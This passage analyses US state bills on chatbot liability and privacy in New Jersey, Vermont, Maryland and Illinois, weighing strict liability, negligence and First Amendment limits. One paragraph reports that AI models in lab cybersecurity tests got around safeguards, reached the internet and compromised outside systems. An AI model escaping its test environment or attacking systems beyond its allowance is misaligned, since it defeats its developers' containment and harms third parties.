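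Ross Barnes, founder of the British AI consultancy Galahad, expects companies to respond differently. He told Giella that other states would copy the first one to classify chatbots as products, and that companies would meet the toughest state's rules everywhere "rather than run fifty versions". Product liability law spread in roughly this way. California's highest court adopted strict liability in 1963, and most other states followed within about two decades. A large developer is unlikely to abandon a state of more than nine million people, so Barnes is probably right about the biggest companies. Ramirez's warning is more believable for a small firm with few customers in New Jersey.

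Barnes also cautioned against rules tied to today's technology, because AI changes quickly. A5607 mostly avoids this by leaving the details of how to reduce risks to the attorney general, who can revise regulations without a new statute.

### A5090, the bill with a reasonable-efforts defence

The other hearing covered three bills, including A5090, the GAI Accountability Act, which Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy, a first-term Democrat, introduced in May. A5090 shares A5607's premise that companies will be more careful if carelessness costs them money. Macurdy told the committee that companies facing "the real possibility of civil liability" would take stronger measures.

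Macurdy also cited cybersecurity tests in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had got around safeguards, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Anthropic then reported three incidents, which it blamed on test environments that it had wrongly left connected to the internet. These incidents support Macurdy's general argument for regulation, but they have little to do with chatbots that harm their users.

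| | A5607 | A5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Chatbot providers, including distributors | Generative AI platforms |
| Main target | Misuse of chats and injuries to users | Specified harmful conduct, including offences involving children |
| Civil penalty | $5,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |
| Effect of taking care | No defence to the bill's injury liability | Reasonable efforts are a defence |
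| Who can sue | Attorney general and users | Attorney general |
| Progress | In Appropriations after a 5–1–1 vote | Hearing on 19 October without a vote |

Suppose a companion app draws a 13-year-old into sexual conversations and she needs psychiatric treatment. If A5090 covered the conduct, the company could avoid the $20,000 penalty by proving that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent such conversations, perhaps with filters and age checks. If it failed to prove that, the penalty would go to the state, not her family. Under A5607, her family could sue for her losses even if the company had made reasonable efforts, though they might have to prove that the app was defective.

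A5090's defence rewards companies for investing in safety, and A5607's liability rule compensates people who are harmed despite that investment. The legislature could pass both, but it should then say how they interact.

### What New Jersey residents think

Giella reports that 74% of New Jersey residents in the Rutgers study said they had used AI tools, compared with 68% nationally, and that 59% of the residents favoured strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks.

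The Rutgers study helps the sponsors politically, but it doesn't show whether residents support A5607. Rutgers carried it out before the bill existed, and someone who wants strict regulation might prefer safety testing or age limits to a law that makes careful companies pay for injuries. It would be more informative to ask residents whether a shop should be liable for advice from a chatbot it rented, and whether they would accept closer monitoring of their chats in return for safer answers.

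### The steps left

A5607 was still in the Appropriations Committee in mid-November, and there have been no reports of a vote since. That committee looks at what bills would cost the state. The main expense would be the attorney general's work writing the risk rules and enforcing the law. Civil penalties might cover part of that expense. The committee can approve the bill as it stands, amend it or leave it without a vote.

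The bill would then need 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 21 in the 40-member Senate, normally after a Senate committee had considered it. None of the reports on A5607 mentions a Senate companion, an identical bill that would save time by letting committees in both chambers work in parallel. If the Senate changed the Assembly's text, the Assembly would have to vote again.

Governor Mikie Sherrill could sign the bill, veto it outright or issue a conditional veto, which returns a bill to the legislature with proposed changes. Simple majorities in both chambers can accept those changes, while overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each. A conditional veto would let Sherrill fix specific problems, such as the missing definition of "user", without rejecting the whole bill. If the bill does not become law before the two-year session ends in January 2028, the sponsors would have to introduce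 it again.

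## Vermont and Maryland: the model before two other legislatures

The model bill reached the Vermont and Maryland legislatures months before it reached New Jersey's, and neither state passed it. Vermont's version never left its first committee. Maryland's version stalled after a full hearing at which business groups opposed it. A different Maryland chatbot bill advanced further, and EPIC's objections to it show how the model bill is meant to survive a First Amendment challenge.

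### Vermont's H.784

Representative Monique Priestley introduced H.784 with 19 co-sponsors. In its launch announcement of 22 January, EPIC named Vermont as the state where the model had already been introduced, but LegiScan's *VT H0784* (2026), a bill-tracking page, puts the first reading on 27 January. BillTrack50 (2026), another tracker, dates a similar Arizona bill to 20 January, so Arizona's bill may have been officially introduced first, even though Vermont was the first state the groups announced.

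The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the regulation of chatbots* (2026), Priestley's version of the model, repeats most of the January text almost word for word, including the ten-year limit on keeping chats and the $5,000 in damages. It sets the age for parental consent at 18, the stricter of the model's two options.

H.784 edits the model's right of access so that a provider would have to supply every chat log it keeps, in a usable format. The model's own wording might not cover chats that a provider stores in an inconvenient format.

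H.784 also raises the damages a provider could owe when its chatbot promises confidentiality. The model bill treats these promises as disclosure violations, for which it caps a user's fixed damages at $5,000 in total. H.784 moves the rule to the data section, which sets fixed damages at $5,000 per violation. If a chatbot promised Ruth confidentiality in 100 conversations, its provider could owe $500,000 instead of $5,000.

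Under H.784, the duty to prevent injury also covers only injuries "to a user". Maryland's S.B. 827 and Illinois's H.B. 5044 have the same limit. New Jersey's sponsors therefore didn't invent the wording that leaves bystanders out of A5607, and their drafters may have started from another state's bill.

The House sent H.784 to its Committee on Commerce and Economic Development, and LegiScan records no further action. A consumer privacy law that Vermont passed instead suggests that H.784 struggled because it would have let users sue and no state had a similar law. *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, a review of the session by the law firm DRM, says that only the attorney general can enforce the new privacy law. Legislators moved that law closer to those of neighbouring states after business groups worried that Vermont would become an outlier.

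Legislators also dropped chatbot provisions from a bill on data brokers and abandoned a proposed two-year moratorium on AI chatbots in schools. However, they passed H.816, which prohibits AI systems from providing therapy without a qualified professional but does not address most of the subjects in the model bill.

### Maryland's rewrite

Senator Katie Fry Hester introduced S.B. 827, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, on 6 February 2026. Delegates led by Lily Qi sponsored an identical House bill, H.B. 1250. EPIC (2026) described S.B. 827 as based on the model, and so did Parikh's *Written Testimony in Support of Senate Bill 827* (2026), given on behalf of the Alliance for Secure AI. But the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) departs from the model much more than Vermont's bill does.

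| | Vermont H.784 | Maryland S.B. 827 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Any automated system that simulates conversation | Generative AI that gives adaptive replies in ordinary language |
| Parental consent | Under 18, for any processing of chats or personal data | Under 13, for training on chats or using data from outside them |
| Training on minors' chats | Banned | Allowed with consent, from a parent if the child is under 13 |
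| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start, hourly and on request | The same, in pop-ups the user must answer, plus a permanent warning |
| Wiretap warrant for chats | Required | No rule |
| Damages for data violations | $5,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater | Actual losses, plus up to three times as much for knowing violations |
| Liability for injuries to users | Applies despite reasonable care | "Strictly liable" |

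Maryland's rule on parental consent is more workable, because a chatbot could answer a child's question without waiting for a parent. But it gives weaker protection on training, which a 14-year-old could agree to without a parent. Ruth would also find it harder to sue over a privacy violation, because without a fixed sum she would have to prove a loss.

S.B. 827 distinguishes between developers and operators, while the model bill has only "chatbot providers". If a furniture shop rented its chatbot from a software firm, the firm would be the developer and the shop would be the operator. The firm would have to build the warnings, and the shop would have to display them. Either could be liable for an injury.

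Some of S.B. 827's drafting is risky because it forbids operators to offer a chatbot that is *capable of* giving advice that requires a licence, in violation of state licensing laws. Almost any general-purpose chatbot can give medical advice. The model bill forbids a provider to imply that a chatbot's answer is equivalent to a doctor's, but S.B. 827 could restrict the answer itself.

### EPIC's testimony and its allies

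The Senate Finance Committee heard S.B. 827 on 12 March. Williams, Winters and Bouffard, who wrote the model, all testified for the bill. A second EPIC employee, Kendall Schrohe, spoke on behalf of Design It For Us, a youth-led group.

In written testimony dated two days earlier, EPIC (2026) called the bill the "most effective, workable, and constitutional" way to protect Marylanders from chatbots. EPIC argued that the bill would extend the state's privacy protections to what people tell chatbots, and that the attorney general could update the safety rules as the technology changed.

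EPIC also told the committee that providers would have to reduce any risks the attorney general identified. The model's January text contains that duty, but S.B. 827 as introduced does not. The bill requires monthly safety tests and publication of the findings, but it does not expressly require providers to fix any problems found.

The testimony cites a unanimous endorsement from the Maryland Cybersecurity Council's subcommittee on digital rights, trustworthy AI and cybercrime. EPIC sits on that subcommittee, so the endorsement is less independent than it sounds.

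Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University in New Jersey, gave a different reason for supporting the bill. Many chatbot laws require safeguards against particular dangers, such as conversations that encourage suicide. In *Written Testimony of Gaia Bernstein* (2026), she argued that liability would also cover addictive design and the gradual harm of replacing friends with chatbots. The bill's wording is broad enough to include both, but gradual harm would be very hard to prove in court. A teenager who became isolated over two years would have to show that using the chatbot caused the isolation rather than resulted from it.

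### Who opposed S.B. 827

Ten business groups opposed the bill, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026). They included retailers, advertisers, film studios, video game companies and wireless carriers as well as technology associations. The range of opponents reflects the bill's scope, since a shop or a game studio can be an operator. Bankers and county governments supported the bill on the condition that it be amended. Counties had a direct interest because the bill would also apply to chatbots that state and local governments offer.

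Liability was a central objection. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce (2026) complained that providers would be "automatically liable" for injuries. The technology industry association Chamber of Progress warned in *Oppose SB 827* (2026) that residents could lose access to AI tools they use for education, accessibility and everyday tasks.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made a more detailed case in *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), which argues that strict liability judges companies by outcomes instead of conduct. A developer might build a system that is safe for one purpose and then have to pay because a customer used it for another. BSA proposed a duty of care instead, ideally with a list of steps that companies could take to meet it. It also wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law.

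BSA is right that a developer can't control everything its customers do, and S.B. 827 has no rule for how a developer and an operator should share the cost of an injury. But a duty of care would require injured users to prove that the company was careless, mostly from its own records. If only the attorney general could enforce the bill, those users would also lose the right to sue that it gives them.

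BSA's objection to monthly testing is stronger, because the same schedule would apply to a companion app and to a tool that helps people organise files. But regulating AI by the danger of each use makes sense only if the dangerous uses include conversation. BSA suggests concentrating on AI that decides who gets housing, healthcare or jobs, which would miss the conversations about suicide and delusions that prompted the model bill.

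The committee never voted on S.B. 827. The session ended in April, and the Maryland General Assembly's page for the bill, last updated on 28 May, lists no action after the March hearing. H.B. 1250 did not pass the House either.

### H.B. 952 and EPIC's objections

H.B. 952 dealt only with companion chatbots. Jason Buckel, a Republican, was the lead sponsor, and the 19 other sponsors, including Qi, came from both parties. The bill required companies to prevent certain conversations about self-harm and sex, refer suicidal users to crisis services, warn users that the chatbot was not human, and handle complaints. LegiPlex's *Maryland House Bill HB952* (2026) shows that the bill passed the House on 21 March and reached a Senate committee two days later.

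Williams testified on 26 March. In a letter to the same committee, EPIC (2026) supported the bill's aims but said that without major amendments it would be "unworkable, ineffective" and a potentially expensive litigation risk.

One basic problem was that the bill referred to developers, operators, chatbot providers and controllers, apparently interchangeably, but defined only operators. If one company built a companion app and another sold it, neither could be sure which duties were its own.

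EPIC also objected to the definition of a companion chatbot, which depended on whether the system could meet a user's "social needs". The bill did not define that phrase, and people's needs differ. The bill also limited an exemption for voice assistants using the phrase "likely to elicit emotional responses", which was no clearer. EPIC pointed out that even a forecast of sunshine pleases some people and disappoints others.

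EPIC's replacement text removed those phrases but hardly widened the definition. It would cover only chatbots that simulate a human friend or companion and recall what the user said in earlier conversations. A company could avoid coverage by designing its companion app not to recall earlier conversations, and a provider might argue that Ruth's general-purpose assistant doesn't simulate a friend. EPIC did narrow the exemption for chatbots built into other services and applications, so that it applied only to video games.

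Industry groups made the opposite complaint. Chamber of Progress' *Oppose HB 952* (2026) called the definition broad enough to include low-risk educational tools. Both complaints are plausible, because a vague definition can cover a harmless tutor and still let a harmful chatbot fall outside it.

The data and complaint rules seemed to come from laws written for social media. H.B. 952 prohibited companies from using information about a person's emotional state to tailor "algorithms". EPIC wanted it to prohibit tailoring a chatbot's *outputs* to make people use it longer or more often. The bill also required companies to take down harmful content after a complaint. A social network can delete a post, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there may be nothing to take down. EPIC proposed that companies adjust their safeguards to prevent similar answers.

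EPIC's edits strike out a duty to ensure that a chatbot does not harm a user, which is worded almost the same as in S.B. 827. They also replace the model's term "chatbot provider" in a sentence about liability despite reasonable care. The House had therefore probably added a version of the model's liability rule to H.B. 952 before passing it. If so, the rule passed one chamber in a bill that EPIC considered unworkable.

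The Senate did not advance the bill. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had also opposed it unless it was amended. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists it as inactive. Maryland enacted neither bill during the session.

### Why the model mostly avoids regulating words

Courts apply their hardest test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or viewpoint. The state must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Courts usually apply easier tests to rules on commercial advertising and to laws that affect speech only incidentally, while a rule about the strength of ladder rivets raises no speech question.

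H.B. 952 restricted outputs that "relate to" self-harm or "concern" sexually explicit conduct. EPIC observed that these terms also cover sex education and messages discouraging self-harm. Read literally, the bill restricted the crisis referrals it required.

EPIC's solution was to target outputs that "encourage" suicide, "affirm" a user's decision to die, or "direct or induce" a minor to engage in sexual conduct. It reasoned that companies would probably disclaim such messages, which would weaken any claim that they had a right to express them.

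That wording is safer but still open to a First Amendment challenge. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a case about a man who went online to urge suicidal people to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide and kept only the ban on assisting it. A chatbot company has a weaker free speech claim than a human speaker, but users also have a right to receive information, whether or not the company endorses it.

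The model bill largely avoids this argument because most of its rules concern what a company does with chats, how it tests and designs its chatbot, and who pays for injuries. EPIC told Maryland's senators that S.B. 827 was on "strong constitutional footing" because it did not regulate "any content or expression".

That was an overstatement. S.B. 827 restricted professional advice, which is content, and required companies to display warnings. The model bill also restricts what a chatbot may say about its qualifications. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. A state can punish a chatbot's false claim to be a cardiologist much more easily than it can restrict general information about a racing heart.

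### How similar laws have fared in court

Rules about data can also restrict speech. A Vermont law stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing, and stopped drug companies from using those records to promote their products, unless the doctor agreed. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) because it singled out marketing and drug companies while letting others use the same records.

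The model's ban on selling chat logs is easier to defend because it applies to every buyer and every purpose. The advertising ban looks more like Vermont's old law, since it singles out one commercial use. But a state has a stronger privacy interest in protecting Ruth's fears about her heart than a doctor's prescribing habits, and companies could still show advertisements chosen without using her chats. The advertising ban would probably survive a serious court challenge.

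Court decisions on design rules are mixed. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states mostly refused to block California's limits on personalised "addictive feeds" for minors. But it blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default, because that rule depended on the content of what the company displayed. A court can therefore block a rule even if it is described as regulating design. The limits on feeds survived partly because NetChoice, the industry group that sued, had not shown that they were unconstitutional in most situations, so companies could still challenge particular uses of them.

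But in August 2024 the same court had found that part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code probably violated the First Amendment. That part required companies to assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material, which the court said made companies judge and suppress lawful speech on the state's behalf.

That ruling points to a legal risk in the model's January text and in A5607, which follows it. Both require companies to reduce "risks of harm" that the attorney general describes. If the attorney general listed conversations about dieting as a risk, a company would have to change what its chatbot says about a lawful subject. The June text is safer because its duty to act covers only design features that endanger minors. A limit on late-night notifications would be easy to defend under that text, but a limit on affectionate language would not, because it would restrict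 what the chatbot says.

### Whether liability also burdens speech

A state can restrict speech through lawsuits as well as bans. The US Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel suit by an elected city commissioner, that the First Amendment limits the damages a court can award over speech. Character Technologies relied on this principle in *Garcia*. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, supported the company's request for an early appeal.

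Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, partly because the threat of such lawsuits could discourage people from sharing ideas. If Ruth sued over an answer that mistook a heart attack for anxiety, the chatbot's provider would compare itself to that publisher.

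Ruth could reasonably reply that the publisher hadn't written the book, whereas the provider built the system that wrote her answer and could test it before release. The court in *Winter* also distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An answer tailored to Ruth's symptoms is somewhat like a chart. But a chatbot can also discuss politics or write a poem, so no single comparison will settle every case.

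The critics' best argument resembles EPIC's own objection to H.B. 952, that a ban on outputs related to self-harm would block helpful answers along with harmful ones. Strict liability could have the same effect, because a company that can't protect itself by being careful may make its chatbot refuse to discuss the subject. A refusal could also hurt a suicidal user, who might then sue. But it is harder to prove that a refusal caused an injury than that an answer did, so the law would still push companies to have their chatbots say less.

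Courts could uphold the liability rule in general but reject some uses of it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court made it difficult to strike down an entire law before anyone has applied it, because the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. The model's liability rule would probably survive that kind of challenge because it has many legitimate uses, such as claims over missing age checks or broken crisis alerts. Companies could then raise the First Amendment in individual cases, and would have their strongest defense where the plaintiff complained only about what the chatbot said.

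EPIC is therefore right that the model is safer than a list of forbidden topics. The model's limits on selling chats and training on them are the least vulnerable to legal challenge, and liability for the wording of an answer is the most vulnerable. Legislators could strengthen that part by tying liability to a defect in the chatbot's design, testing or warnings. This would follow the distinction the judge drew in *Garcia*, but it would make some injured users' cases harder to win.

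### Eight states and no enactment

By early December 2026, legislators had introduced the model or part of it in eight states: Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, New Jersey, South Carolina and Vermont. Fairplay had counted seven states by 10 July, and New Jersey became the eighth in October.

The bills vary in how much they borrow from the model. Illinois H.B. 5044 takes only the liability rule. Louisiana Legislature's *HB 791* (2026) uses the January text's defined terms and covers data, disclosures and security. The Arizona Legislature's *chatbot regulations; personal data; requirements* also follows the model closely but omits an important exception. The model requires consent before a chatbot draws on personal data, except for what the user has typed. Without that exception, Arizona's version could require a provider to get Ruth's formal consent before its chatbot used her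 own description of her father's death to answer her.

No state appeared to have enacted any part of the model by early December. Gluck and Fryc's tracker lists 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states, none of them among the eight. Arizona came closest to joining those 15 states. Its legislature passed a different chatbot bill, but its governor vetoed it.

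## Illinois H.B. 5044: the liability rule on its own

Illinois legislators considered the most disputed part of the model bill as a separate bill. On 10 February 2026, Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, a Democrat, introduced H.B. 5044, a two-page bill that would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users. It has no rules on data, advertising or disclosure, so the debate focused on whether a company should pay for an injury that it took reasonable care to prevent.

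### What the bill would do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) takes its definitions of "chatbot", "chatbot provider" and "user" almost word for word from the model bill. It treats chatbots as products and gives providers a duty to ensure that the use of their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user". A provider would be liable for an injury even if it had taken all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. A harmed user could sue for actual damages, a court order and reasonable legal fees.

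The Illinois bill explicitly lets injured users sue, whereas the model leaves it unclear whether they can. It also makes the provider pay their legal fees, which the model does only in data and disclosure cases. Americans normally pay their own lawyers, and an injury case may need costly medical experts. In *Illinois Widens Reach of Product Liability*, a defence lawyer's guide to the pending bills, Warnick (2026) expects the fee rule to make many more disputes worth pursuing.

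H.B. 5044 would not help bystanders, because only users can sue under it and it classifies chatbots as products only "for purposes of this Act". The model bill's product clause, by contrast, covers product liability lawsuits in general.

The bill deems chatbots products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions". The wording is garbled, but it probably means that the usual rules for products apply. In Illinois, those rules have required an unreasonably dangerous condition in the product since *Suvada v. White Motor Co.* (1965). But like the model, the bill makes a provider liable for "any injury" it causes and doesn't mention a defect.

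Gong-Gershowitz's explanation supports the narrower reading. In a statement from the Illinois House Democrats, she said chatbot companies should meet "exactly the same standard we apply to any other dangerous product".

### The May hearing and the bill's fate

The bill had stalled before EPIC testified for it. It went to the Judiciary – Civil Committee on 4 March and back to the Rules Committee on 27 March (Illinois General Assembly, *HB5044*, 2026). Warnick calls that return the usual sign that a bill will not advance further that session.

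On 4 May a House working group on AI, which Gong-Gershowitz chairs, held a hearing on four bills, including H.B. 5044. Kara Williams of EPIC urged legislators to advance H.B. 5044, calling it "an important step toward accountability for tech companies" (EPIC, 2026). The state attorney general's office also supported the bill. The Center Square reports that Ashley Hokenson, a deputy attorney general, said the office had reviewed cases of chatbots harming people with false information.

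The bill remained stalled after the hearing. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *CHATBOT PROVIDER-LIABILITY*, lists it as in committee, with Gong-Gershowitz as its only sponsor. The bill will lapse when the General Assembly's term ends in January 2027 unless legislators pass it first.

Illinois did enact a different AI law on 6 July. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law imposes safety and reporting duties on large AI developers and requires them to hire an independent auditor every year. Audits may prevent some injuries, but they don't determine who pays for the injuries that still happen.

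### NetChoice's argument

NetChoice made the fullest case against the bill three days before the hearing. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026) argues that strict liability suits products like brake pads, medicines and electrical parts because they stay the same after they are made, they fail in ways the maker can foresee, and investigators can trace an injury back to the fault.

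NetChoice argues that chatbots differ on every point. Providers keep updating and retraining them. The same answer can help one user and harm another, depending on what users type and how they interpret the reply. No company can predict every failure before release. Strict liability would therefore, in NetChoice's view, expose companies to unlimited claims over harms they could not foresee, and some would stop developing useful products.

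NetChoice would rely on Illinois's existing fraud and negligence laws, under which liability depends on whether a company lied or was careless. If those laws fail to cover something, such as misleading claims about what an AI system can do, NetChoice wants legislators to amend them.

It also objects to the drafting. The bill doesn't explain when a provider has caused an injury, so a company might have to pay when a user misused the chatbot or ignored its warnings. The bill's definition of a chatbot might also cover a page of Google results, a Spotify playlist description or a spoken GPS direction.

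Other trade groups took a similar position. CCIA (2026) told Maryland legislators that product liability was designed for physical defects and that applying it to generative software was unprecedented. BSA (2026) sent Illinois legislators a letter on H.B. 5044 on the same day as NetChoice. Later in May, NetChoice repeated the point about unforeseeable behaviour when it opposed a bill on AI companions (*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 316*, 2026).

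### Are chatbots too changeable for strict liability?

The objection that chatbots change is weak, because the provider makes the changes. A company that retrains its chatbot can test the new version before releasing it and record which version wrote each answer. The chat log also preserves the exact words the user read, which is better evidence than most brake failures leave.

Product liability law covers medicines, even though the same pill can help one patient and kill another and no drug company can predict every reaction. That is awkward for NetChoice. But under the official commentary on Section 402A, the 1965 rule on strict liability, a useful drug that nobody can make completely safe is not defective if its maker prepared it properly and gave adequate warnings. Chatbot providers could reasonably ask for similar treatment, which H.B. 5044 would deny them if it requires no defect.

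A company can know that some failures will happen without predicting each one. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper on the false material that AI tools put in court filings, argues that such fabrication may be "a foreseeable engineering risk". The paper still holds the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents. But lawyers are trained to check citations, and most patients can't check a dose in the same way, which is a reason to put more of the responsibility for medical advice on the company.

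NetChoice is right that the definition should exclude playlist descriptions and driving directions, because the bill is meant for conversational systems. A short list of exemptions would do that.

### Why make a careful company pay?

One reason is that the provider knows most about the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a rival model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, states that leading developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe. Under strict liability, an injured user needs less of that evidence.

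The provider can also spread the cost. If a chatbot with 10 million subscribers caused $20 million of injuries a year, the provider could cover them by charging each subscriber $2 more a year. A free service would need another source of money, perhaps advertising. Insurance may be harder to arrange, because one bad update could injure many people at once, while ordinary accidents usually happen separately.

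The third reason is that strict liability gives companies a financial incentive to invest in safety. Suppose a system for checking drug advice would cost $2 million and prevent four injuries costing $1 million each. A provider that must pay for every injury saves $2 million by installing it. Under negligence, the provider has the same incentive only if it expects a court to learn that the system was available and fault the provider for not using it. Strict liability doesn't push companies to spend without limit on safety, because if the system cost $6 million, the provider would do better to compensate the four users.

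However, a provider pays for its chatbot's bad answers without receiving the full value of the good ones. If the chatbot's health advice saved a hundred lives and injured four people, the provider would owe damages to the four and might earn nothing extra from the hundred. It could stop the chatbot from answering health questions, which would hurt people who struggle to see a doctor. This argument is a better version of NetChoice's warning about innovation. A defect test can reduce the problem by letting a court weigh a chatbot's benefits against its risks.

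H.B. 5044 would hold a chatbot company to a stricter standard than a human professional. Patients who sue a pharmacist over bad advice, for example, generally have to prove negligence. The bill would therefore treat the two differently, though Ross Barnes, the AI consultant who supports New Jersey's bill, told Giella that a customer who gets bad advice cares who is responsible, not whether a person or a model gave it. The stricter standard may be justified, since a chatbot can repeat one mistake to thousands of people and no licensing board supervises it. Gong-Gershowitz described the bill as closing a "loophole", but it goes further than that.

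### What legal scholars propose

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) favours keeping strict liability available for AI. According to the article, courts have made "strict" product liability more like negligence over time. In design and warning cases, they often ask whether the company could have used a reasonable alternative or should have given a better warning. Liability remains strict for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one ladder out of thousands. The article considers such liability without fault a "viable path" for AI, especially where nobody can identify who was at fault.

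*Acting with AI* (2026) would use strict liability more selectively. It considers the rule suitable when an AI system works as a limited tool and a defect in it causes the harm. When a person and an AI system have planned something together over a long period, the paper would have courts examine their interaction and decide who was responsible for what. If the evidence needed for that is no longer available, strict liability would serve victims better.

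This distinction is useful for chatbots because one wrong answer about a pill resembles a faulty tool much more than months of conversation do. H.B. 5044 treats both the same way. But the distinction would be hard to apply to a user who asked hundreds of questions about one illness, and companies would have a reason to describe every injury as the result of a long collaboration.

### Medication advice under three legal rules

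Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, died in early 2026 after reducing her dose of the drug that controlled her seizures. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), ChatGPT helped her lower the dose from 400 milligrams a day towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said the reduction was unsafe and could trigger seizures.

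Her parents sued OpenAI in California on 27 October, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Their claims include product liability (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). No court has yet tested whether the lower dose contributed to her death.

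A simpler case shows how the legal rules differ. Suppose Ruth lives in Illinois and the pills in her photo are beta blockers, which slow the heart. They make her tired, so she asks the chatbot whether she can stop taking them, and it tells her to stop that day. Stopping beta blockers suddenly can trigger a heart attack in some patients. Ruth has one a week later, and her losses total $200,000.

Under negligence, she has to prove that the provider was careless. She would probably lose if doctors had tested the chatbot on thousands of drug questions and found very few errors. She would have a strong case if the tests had revealed this particular error and the provider had released the chatbot anyway.

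Under ordinary product liability, she must convince a court that the chatbot is a product and prove that it was defective. She could argue that the provider should have designed it to check every drug answer against the official label. Whether that design was practical would matter more than how careful the provider was.

Ruth might also argue that her answer had a manufacturing defect, like the one cracked ladder. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so this one might have given 999 people the right advice and her the wrong advice. If a court agreed, she would not have to propose a better design. The provider would reply that occasional errors are a known feature of the design and affect every copy.

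Read literally, H.B. 5044 would require Ruth to prove only that the provider's chatbot caused her heart attack. The table shows the likely results, assuming in the first three rows that she can prove the wrong answer caused the heart attack.

| What happened | Negligence | Defect-based product liability | H.B. 5044, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests revealed the error before release | Ruth probably wins | Ruth probably wins | Ruth wins |
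| Careful tests missed the error, but a practical label check would have caught it | Ruth probably loses | Ruth probably wins | Ruth wins |
| No practical design would have caught the error | Ruth loses | Ruth probably loses | Ruth wins |
| The chatbot told her to ask her doctor first, but she stopped anyway | Ruth loses | Ruth loses | Ruth probably loses |

If a court decided that H.B. 5044 requires a defect, the bill's results would match those in the product liability column. Ruth would still benefit, because she wouldn't have to argue that a chatbot is a product, and the provider would pay her legal fees if she won.

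Liability is hardest to justify in the third row. No practical precaution would have prevented the injury, so the argument for making the provider pay is mainly that it spreads the loss. That may be reason enough when Ruth would otherwise face a $200,000 bill, but the case is weaker than in the second row, where the provider could have prevented the injury.

### Proving the cause

Under all three rules, Ruth has to prove that she stopped taking the pills because of the chatbot's answer, and that stopping them caused her heart attack. If she had written "I've decided to stop" before asking, the provider would argue that the answer made no difference. To prove that stopping the pills caused the heart attack, she would need a cardiologist's evidence. Her father's early death could help the provider argue that she might have had a heart attack anyway.

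Wan's parents face a similar difficulty. People with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medicine, so a dangerous dosing plan doesn't by itself prove what caused a particular death.

H.B. 5044's causation requirement also addresses part of NetChoice's worry about misuse, because the bill covers only injuries that the provider "causes". A court would probably apply the usual tests for causation. But a provider might still have to pay someone who tricked a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions and was injured by following them. The sponsor could prevent this by excluding injuries from deliberate misuse that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

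### When the user is partly to blame

The provider would also blame Ruth for not reading the leaflet that came with her pills. In an Illinois negligence case, a jury can reduce her damages by her share of the fault. If she were 30% at fault, she would receive $140,000. If she were more than 50% at fault, she would receive nothing.

Illinois treats users more generously under strict product liability. In *Coney v. J.L.G. Industries* (1983), the state supreme court held that a consumer's careless failure to discover or guard against a defect does not reduce the damages. Misusing the product or knowingly accepting a danger can reduce them. Failing to check the chatbot's answer would therefore not reduce Ruth's damages, but stopping the pills suddenly might if her doctor had told her never to do so. H.B. 5044 doesn't mention the user's fault, but its reference to "other product liability actions"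 suggests the same rules would apply.

Jurors may find it hard to divide blame between a user and a chatbot. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about harm involving AI, one of them about a weight-loss plan, and divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, the company that deployed it and the person who used it. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system.

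The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. In between 27% and 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured it, participants moved some of that blame to the victim or the user. Ruth is both the victim and the user, so either shift would count against her.

Suppose a juror in a negligence case first blames the chatbot for 40% of Ruth's injury, the provider for 40% and Ruth for 20%. What she receives depends on where the chatbot's share goes:

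- All to the provider: Ruth is 20% at fault and receives $160,000.
- Half to each: Ruth is 40% at fault and receives $120,000.
- All to Ruth: she is 60% at fault and receives nothing.

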